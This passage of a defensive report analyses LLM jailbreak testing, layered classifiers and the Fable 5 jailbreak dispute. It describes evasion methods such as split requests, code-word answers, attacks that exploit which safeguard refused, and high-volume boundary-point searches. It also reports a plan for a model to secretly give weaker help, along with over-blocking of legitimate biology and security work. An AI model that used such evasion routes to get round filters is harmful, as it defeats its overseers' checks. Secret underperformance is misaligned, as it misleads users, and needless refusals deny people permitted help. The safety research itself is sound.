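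Anthropic's tests show that a search can miss existing jailbreaks. In a bounty that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants sent 569,000 queries to one version of the company's filters, and none found a jailbreak that got detailed enough answers to all eight target questions. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The rule of three would have put the success rate below about five per million queries, but it doesn't apply when people learn from each failure and change their next attempt.

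A result can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly reruns a set of 542 biology prompts because the same model can respond differently on different days. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Such a change could make a model easier or harder to jailbreak, so a count of zero from July needs retesting before anyone relies on it in December.

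### The attacks FAR.AI left out

The FAR.AI study used only static attacks, whose content the team fixed in advance. Even the follow-up messages stayed the same whatever the model answered. The team excluded attacks that use the target's responses to improve the next attempt, because repeating that search for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. It also tested only chat answers, so the results don't cover models that act through tools.

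Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Leaving out adaptive attacks therefore matters most for the two models where the testing found nothing, and it may help explain why AISI succeeded against GPT-5.6 and FAR.AI did not.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards accounts for this limitation. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered version of these static attacks should reliably produce operational help with the five kinds of threat. Developers can meet the standard with defences that competitors have publicly described and already use. Failing it is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but FAR.AI cautions that the leaderboard sets only a minimum and that doing well on it doesn't show the safeguards are sound.

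FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for public purchasing. That would push the weakest providers to improve but also encourage them to train specifically against these 67 blocks. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks over time, which it must do for a pass to remain informative.

Large contests give some idea of what adaptive human attackers can do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants broke every ranked model at least once, although only about a quarter of them succeeded at all. These numbers don't show how many of the successful attacks would work on other requests.

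### What testers mean by "universal"

Anthropic's researchers use several thresholds to judge how broadly a jailbreak works. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on most target questions in a domain. In their tests, an attack is "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Their strictest count requires that much detail in all eight answers. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks on an older version of Anthropic's filters, but only four met the strictest requirement, so a company could accurately report either number.

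For the newest system in that study, testers found one high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts and none that met the strictest requirement. That is 0.005 high-risk attacks found per thousand queries, the lowest rate among the systems compared. The previous version's rate was 0.009, but with only one attack found on the newest system, the difference could easily be chance.

OpenAI's bounty rules require success on every question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its main prize for a single prompt that got answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions and offered a smaller prize to the first team that got answers to all of them using several prompts. OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 when it turned the bounty into a permanent private programme in July.

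It's hard to say whether OpenAI's definition is stricter than FAR.AI's, because each could accept a technique that the other rejects. A technique that works on 60 of FAR.AI's 72 biology requests is universal by FAR.AI's rule but might fail one of OpenAI's five questions. A prompt that gets answers to all five might work on only half of the 72. OpenAI's rule also rejects any attack that gets an answer but triggers moderation, so a partial bypass can't win the main prize.

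Davies puts more weight on reuse. He describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly to carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. Such a recipe is closer to what a serious attacker needs, but it is harder to score because the tester has to follow a long task, not just grade separate answers.

Other rankings, such as Gray Swan's, measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, not whether one technique works across many requests. For requests about biological weapons, this chance was 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance per attempt would give an attacker about a 77% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. A model with no known universal jailbreak can therefore still be vulnerable to many narrow ones.

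The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models refuse harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques. It also gives them credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives no credit for harmless answers, so a provider could improve its position by blocking legitimate chemistry or security questions. Artificial Analysis leaves data privacy out of the first version of its index because the right answer depends heavily on context.

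## What does it show when an attack passes some safeguards but not all?

A partial bypass occurs when an attack gets past one safeguard but another stops it. It usually leaks nothing by itself, but it can make a later leak more likely. How much more likely depends on whether the remaining safeguards tend to fail on the same inputs.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a harmful request has to get past an input filter, then the model's trained refusals, then an output monitor. The chance of a full bypass is the chance of passing the filter, times the chance of passing the refusals given that the request passed the filter, times the chance of passing the monitor given that it passed both:

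$$P(\text{full bypass}) = P(F) \times P(R \mid F) \times P(M \mid F, R)$$

Here *F*, *R* and *M* stand for passing the filter, the refusals and the monitor.

Suppose a tester measures each safeguard separately and finds that 10% of attacks get past the filter, 40% get past the refusals and 5% get past the monitor. If the three fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.05, which is 0.2%, or one attack in 500.

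Suppose instead that one disguise weakens all three safeguards. The filter still lets through 10% of attacks, but the model answers 80% of those, and the monitor misses half of the answers. The chance of a full bypass is then 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 4%. This is 20 times the earlier figure, even though each safeguard's separate score could be the same as before. It is also only slightly below the 5% that would get past the monitor alone.

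*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), gives a formula for two safeguards that see the same input:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The two failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are independent. Each *σ* is a standard deviation, the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.30 for the filter and 0.49 for the refusals. In the example, a correlation of about 0.27 is enough to double the share of attacks that get through both the filter and the refusals, from 4% to 8%.

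Correlated safeguards can still be worth having. Adding the refusals to the filter cuts the pass rate from 10% to 8%, a much smaller gain than you would expect from the separate scores. A second safeguard helps unless it lets through everything the first one missed.

### Do real safeguards fail together?

What a partial bypass shows seems to depend on how different the safeguards are. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run, such as publishing a password or deleting a database. These actions resemble a leak of confidential data more than questions about weapons do. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

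A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of those actions, and an AI judge, a chat model that reads each action and gives a verdict, missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3% of actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But two AI judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Yang estimates that any two of the judges were worth only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers under the stricter of two scoring rules.

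A safeguard's score when tested alone also poorly predicted how much it added to the other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter scoring, but they stopped nothing that a group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions but caught a few that the judges had missed.

The good results for rules and judges are limited because nobody was trying to evade these checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set drawn from areas they were not designed for.

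Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers that adapted to each defence. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. The same requests tended to defeat different safeguards, but two runs of one attack on the unprotected model also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation than that.

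Much of the apparent overlap therefore came from the requests themselves, since the model is easier to get to answer some than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard classifier, a separate model trained to spot harmful text. If the model readily answers certain requests, a provider may gain little from replacing one filter with another, but training the model on those requests could help.

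The study also attacked the seven safeguards together. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded than predicted from the safeguards' separate scores. The false refusal rate was also higher than predicted, at 83% rather than 60%. One possible reason is that a safeguard that edits the prompt changes the next one's input. Vicuna-7B is old and weak, so these percentages are a poor guide to current commercial models, but predicting combined performance from separate scores is a problem for them too.

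OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show a similar pattern. In its cybersecurity evaluation, the monitoring system missed about 25% of cases when it checked prompts and 20% when it checked answers. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 5% of cases, but the overall miss rate was 19%. If all three figures come from the same cases, and a flag on either the prompt or the answer counted as a catch, checking prompts added almost nothing to checking answers.

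### A thousand tries

If each attempt has an independent 0.2% chance of bypassing every safeguard, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 346 attempts, compared with 17 if the chance per attempt is 4%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A 0.2% success rate might mean that one technique in 500 always works and the other 499 never do. In that case, an attacker who sends one of the failures 1,000 times gets nothing, while one who picks a technique at random each time has an 86% chance of success. Attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their later odds, while the provider may ban the account or retrain the filter partway through. The 86% figure is best read as a warning that even a small chance per attempt can be a serious risk when software can send thousands of requests.

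The odds shift against the attacker when a task takes many exchanges. Suppose a cyberattack needs 100 exchanges with the model and a single block ends it. An attacker who gets past the safeguards 98% of the time at each exchange would finish only about 13% of such attacks. This supports OpenAI's view that an attacker needs a reliable universal jailbreak for serious cyber misuse.

### What an attacker gains by getting partway

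Once an attacker has a dependable way past the filter, a full bypass depends only on the refusals and the monitor. In the example with independent safeguards, this raises the chance of a full bypass from 0.2% to 2%. The attacker can then focus every later attempt on the two remaining safeguards.

A partial bypass can also become a full one when the system changes. Suppose an attacker gets the shop's assistant to write out another customer's address, but the output monitor blocks the answer. If the shop later lets the assistant send emails but the monitor still checks only chat answers, the same attack could succeed by email. Anthropic's draft system for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating when it combines with other unfixed problems.

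Some systems stop an answer partway through, after the user has seen the beginning. A few words of a long technical procedure may be useless, but the first line of an answer can contain a full phone number.

A refusal can help an attacker if it reveals which safeguard acted. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using requests for dangerous knowledge. They built a pipeline from an open model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier checking requests and another checking answers. Many existing open classifiers did badly against known jailbreaks. The team's best alternative, a general-purpose model given a few examples to follow, reduced the success of those jailbreaks to zero on a set of clearly harmful requests.

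An attack designed for layered pipelines then succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The team counted a request as broken if any of up to 40 attempts worked, so the success rate per attempt was lower. But the conditions favoured the defence, because the team had set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most commercial services could accept. The earlier score of zero showed only that the pipeline stopped attacks that weren't designed for layered pipelines.

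McKenzie and colleagues recommend several changes:

- Refusals should look alike whichever safeguard caused them. For example, the main model could write the refusal after a classifier blocks a request.
- Every request should go through all the stages, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time reveals nothing.
- Providers should keep their safeguard models private and avoid releasing close relatives of them, including through separate moderation services.
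- Safeguard models should differ from anything an attacker can practise on, for instance because the provider trained them on private data.

These measures use extra compute, because every stage runs even on blocked requests, and they deprive developers of an explanation that would help them fix a mistaken refusal. Anthropic's API gives developers the category of policy behind each refusal (see the first section).

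The study's final classifier also differs from Anthropic's in what it reads. It checks only the answer, because wording that gets past the input filter might also get past a second classifier that reads the request. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both the request and the answer, since an answer in code words can look harmless by itself. Each design addresses a weakness in the other, so a provider with enough resources might reasonably run both.

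Hiding the source of a refusal is much less serious than hiding that a safeguard acted. Anthropic tried to hide a safeguard's action in June 2026, when it announced that Claude Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. Within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction, it said it would make the safeguard visible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that a visible block gives attackers an "oracle" for finding out what triggers the classifier, so the provider has to block more harmless requests to compensate. Mowshowitz still thinks secret changes are worse because users can no longer trust ordinary answers. That seems right, and uniform refusals would preserve most of that trust because the user still knows that the system has refused.

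### Testing the model and testing the product

A jailbreak score can describe the model alone or the whole system that customers use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report includes both kinds. One evaluation tests the models against direct attacks, without the classifiers and other protections used in the product. OpenAI presents it as a measure of one layer. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on it as GPT-5.5. On the most severe biology prompts, Sol's own responses were safe 94.3% of the time, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%.

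OpenAI nevertheless calls the GPT-5.6 safeguards its most robust yet. This is consistent with the model's scores, because OpenAI had added activation classifiers and other protections outside the model's training, and scores for the model alone don't measure any improvement from those additions.

OpenAI reports results with and without blocking for one attack, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search. Its researchers ran the jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls.

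| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against all the safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability, so blocking caused the fall to 10%. If blocking was also off for the 83.6% baseline, then Sol's own refusals stopped few of these tasks even without a jailbreak, and nearly all the protection came from the other layers.

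The final 0% applies only to an attack that OpenAI already had and could develop defenses against. As the second section described, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

Older figures on prompt injection, which is more relevant to private data, show that a model's ranking can depend on whether it is tested with added safeguards. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, reproduces Anthropic's results from May 2025 for models that operate a computer. Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of attacks without added safeguards and 89% with them. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better than Opus 4 without safeguards, at 74%, but slightly worse with them, at 88%. Neither model impressed Willison, since even stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security.

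Customers should usually ask for results from the whole product, because that is what an attacker faces. But the score for the model alone matters more for subjects that the classifiers don't cover, such as customers' addresses.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safety layer. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots as evidence and said the attack had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

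Some commentators accepted the claim. Europa Press reported in *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) that a researcher had breached the model's filters in under 48 hours. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a real jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. The strongest protections against dangerous uses are separate classifiers, which stay active even when someone gets past the refusals. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs came from another model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Its review of recent usage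 found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

Pliny and Anthropic could both be right about the layer each was counting. Pliny treats the model's refusals as a safeguard, so getting past them is a jailbreak. Anthropic counts only attacks that pass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. By Anthropic's own account of the outputs that did come from Fable 5, the attack was a partial bypass. Calling it "not a real jailbreak" is too dismissive, because Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among the defences in its layered system.

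Anthropic's argument is also stronger for some of Pliny's subjects than for others. The company described separate safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but did not list psychological manipulation. If no classifier covered that subject, the model's refusals may have been the main protection during a conversation, and getting past them would matter more.

The public evidence can't settle the factual part of the dispute. Screenshots do not reliably show whether Fable 5 or its fallback model wrote an answer. Anthropic's logs could show that, along with any classifier decisions, but outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of them. An independent tester with access to the logs could check both accounts without publishing the prompts.

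A separate report from Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict access to Fable 5 in June. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This time, Anthropic accepted that the technique had bypassed its safeguards, but argued that the bypass was minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

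Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, reviewed the government's report at Anthropic's request and without payment. According to Willison, she argued that finding, fixing and testing bugs is ordinary defensive work and that the model had behaved as intended. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

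## How well do input filters and output monitors hold up?

Anthropic has published test results for several generations of its input filters and output monitors. Over these generations, the filters came to need much less compute and wrongly blocked fewer requests. Testers found jailbreaks less often but kept finding them. The results all concern dangerous knowledge, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more recently about cyberattacks.

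### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the method, gives examples from a constitution about chemical weapons. Its rules allow a model to list common medications or explain high-school chemistry, and prohibit help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifier tends to block too many harmless requests.

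The team then turned the rules into training examples. A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests covering every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any accidental refusals. Software translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also had a model invent new attacks and added harmless requests from contractors. It then fine-tuned language models to tell harmful content from harmless content.

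This method lets a provider respond to a new threat by adding a rule and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks. But synthetic requests may not resemble what customers send, so the classifier may flag harmless questions that the examples don't cover.

The input filter classifies the whole request. Monitoring the output is harder because words can't be taken back once the user has seen them. After each token, the output monitor estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if that probability passes a threshold.

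Setting a classifier's threshold is a separate choice from training it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers, then chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits.

### The private bounty and the public challenge

Two large human tests of the original design had different results and are easily confused. The earlier one was a private bounty. Sharma and colleagues estimate that its 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours". Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got detailed answers to ten prohibited questions. None of the techniques in their 113 reports got even half the detail of an unprotected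 model's answers on all ten, so the bounty found no universal jailbreak.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. It is much easier to make a filter robust if it can reject almost half of all requests.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than the filters. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output monitor had correctly flagged an answer.

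Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. An input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output monitor stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.5%. They did not rewrite the prompts for each combination, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

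Anthropic then built a version that customers could tolerate, using smaller classifiers, more examples of permitted content and new thresholds. In Anthropic's automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

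The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Over about 3,700 combined hours, 339 participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later attributed the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty program", which readers could mistake for the private bounty.

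The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether their answers were detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have repaired weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, a different group with different questions found a universal jailbreak in a week, which shows that the earlier finding of none in thousands of hours was fragile.

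### Reading the request and answer together

As the first section described, attackers got past the separate classifiers by splitting up a harmful request or by having the model answer in code words. These disguises also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker might accept the smaller loss, and the gap between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

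Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the answer in small batches as it appears. The ordinary input filter also worked well when it read both the request and the answer, so no new training method was needed. But a larger classifier now had to read every answer, which raised the cost of the safeguards by half.

To reduce the computation required, Anthropic arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one checked every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which made the final decision. The small classifier could raise many false alarms because they only triggered a second check. It still accounted for about 77% of the system's computation because it processed all the traffic.

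The version Anthropic described in January 2026 replaces the small classifier with an activation classifier. While a language model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest activation classifier, a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here *a*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. The function *σ* converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

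A probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. A probe that reads all its layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first was to average scores over 16 tokens, because one odd token can produce a high score.

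The other change addresses a problem that arises when each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless introduction, but only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the introduction, because one of the two answers is labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then score the introduction as harmless and still flag the description of the weapon.

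In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score combines the two, with slightly more weight on the probe. They work well together partly because they tend to make different mistakes, which reduces the correlated failure discussed in the previous section. On a fixed set of earlier jailbreaks, the probe combined with one classifier did better than two ordinary classifiers combined. On its own, though, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

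Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
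| Activation classifier, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic says the newest system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the version it published in 2025.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. It reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a small sample taken with a different version of the classifiers. In the side-by-side comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so refusals fell by about a third. The newest system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

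The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of work on the newest system. If that system were no stronger than the oldest design, they would have found between three and four on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Combining results from the three designs that read the whole exchange gives firmer evidence. Testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts on those designs, less than half the oldest design's rate. This comparison is also imperfect because the classifiers protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between rounds.

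Anthropic now uses the same arrangement for cybersecurity. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe first picks out cybersecurity-related traffic, and a classifier then helps decide what to block. Anthropic trained this classifier mainly on long tasks in which the model acts through tools, since those create the greatest risk of large-scale abuse. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 calls per task and could return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5.

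### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and an attacker finds a disguise that lowers a clearly dangerous request's score from 0.9 to 0.6. A filter that blocks everything above 0.7 would miss the disguised request. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch it, but would also block every legitimate request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

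The margin also makes some successful jailbreaks less serious. A disguise that shifts the boundary only slightly may get the attacker answers to requests inside the margin, such as routine debugging, but not to the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were of this minor kind.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

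- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are normal work for security professionals but dangerous in the wrong hands.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, more often serve defence.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing security patches.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two categories. Because of the margin, they also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

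Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and falling back to Claude Opus 4.8 is milder than a refusal. But that average covers users with very different rates. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions, so a biologist would have triggered the safeguards constantly, while a novelist might never trigger them.

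Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the biology and cybersecurity filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was being consistent. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that while it refined the classifiers, users might also see more false positives from a separate safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI models.

Some of these restrictions on legitimate use were avoidable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote its biology rules in August, described permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Testing the same jailbreaks before and after the change would show whether the narrower filter is also easier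 to bypass.

The remaining disruption to legitimate work is harder to remove. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Legitimate requests for this kind of work may look almost identical to dangerous ones.

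Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters kept a wide safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. They blocked fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's filters had at launch, but more than the filters on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

### Most alerts can be false

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that detects 95% of attacks raises 95 true alerts. If it also flags 0.05% of the 999,900 harmless requests, it raises about 500 false ones. The share of alerts that come from real attacks is:

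$$\frac{95}{95 + 500} \approx 16\%$$

At 100 attacks per million requests, about five alerts in six point to an innocent customer because attacks are so rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. At ten attacks per million, fewer than 2% of alerts would be true. At 100 attacks per million and a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, about 2.4% would be true.

These rates are realistic, but they come from different tests. The 95% is close to Anthropic's 2025 result from automated testing, and the 0.05% matches the share of traffic that the 2026 system refused. No published test shows one system achieving both against skilled attackers.

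Whether 500 false alerts matter depends on what the provider does with them. If it only blocks the answer, one customer request in 2,000 fails, which most businesses could accept. If it closes an account after every alert, it mostly punishes innocent people. A small team could review 595 alerts by hand, but not the roughly 50,000 false alerts that a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

Repeated alerts from one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single alert. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month would trigger an alert about once every two months. If false alarms were independent, the chance of ten in one month would be below one in a billion.

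False alerts aren't independent. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day could trigger ten in one morning. An operator whose account carries a million harmless requests from its own customers would also collect about 500 false alerts. Account-level monitoring therefore has to compare the number of alerts with the volume and type of work, and a person should review the case before the provider bans anyone.

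### Looking across many requests

In early tests, an automated attack described in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* got past two deployed classifiers: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The fees were only about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's. But UK AISI took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

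The attack was cheap but conspicuous. It needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, 660,000 harmless queries would trigger about 330 alerts. If the filter flagged even a tenth of the same number of attack queries, it would raise 66,000 alerts.

UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. It recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because better classifiers alone may not stop this kind of attack. An attacker could spread queries over many accounts, so monitoring has to connect related accounts as well as count alerts on each one. After UK AISI told them about the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI developed specific measures against it.

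Other defences have also done badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. The researchers still consider filters useful as part of a larger defence, because filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

To monitor across requests, a provider has to store them. Anthropic now stores all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it uses the data only for safety, logs all human access and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. But when a hospital or law firm sends confidential text to these models, another company holds a copy for a month, and that copy needs protection too.

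### Why content filters miss confidential data

A classifier can learn to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent from the text, because they are dangerous whoever receives them. But whether a medical record is confidential depends on who is asking for it, as with the shop customer's address in the first section.

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant receives 1,000 identically worded requests for a patient's record, 990 from doctors entitled to see it and ten from strangers. A filter that reads only the text must treat them all the same way. It can block them all and refuse 990 legitimate requests, or allow them all and leak the record ten times. More training data or a larger classifier wouldn't help, because the information that separates the two groups isn't in the text. Reading the whole exchange wouldn't help either if a stranger can claim to be one of the doctors.

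A safety margin, meaning a stricter threshold, doesn't solve this problem, because requests from doctors and strangers get exactly the same score. It catches more dangerous requests when they look at least somewhat different from ordinary ones.

Some confidential data, such as passwords and payment card numbers, has a recognisable form that a filter can look for. Blocking it is reasonable in a chat where nobody should receive it. The filter can't do the same for an address or a diagnosis that the assistant has to show to the right person.

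Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections looked harmless out of context, so a filter could not flag them without raising many more false alarms. For example, an instruction to send a file to a colleague may be what the user wants, or an attacker may have planted it in an email.

Anthropic faces a similar problem with cybersecurity. It says that legitimate penetration testing differs from a real attack in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Its classifiers can't determine either from a conversation, so Fable 5 blocks such work for everyone, and Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. A clinic can't block every request for a medical record, but it can likewise use the record permissions in its own software to decide who is entitled to one before the model sees the request.

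## What can be extracted from the model itself?

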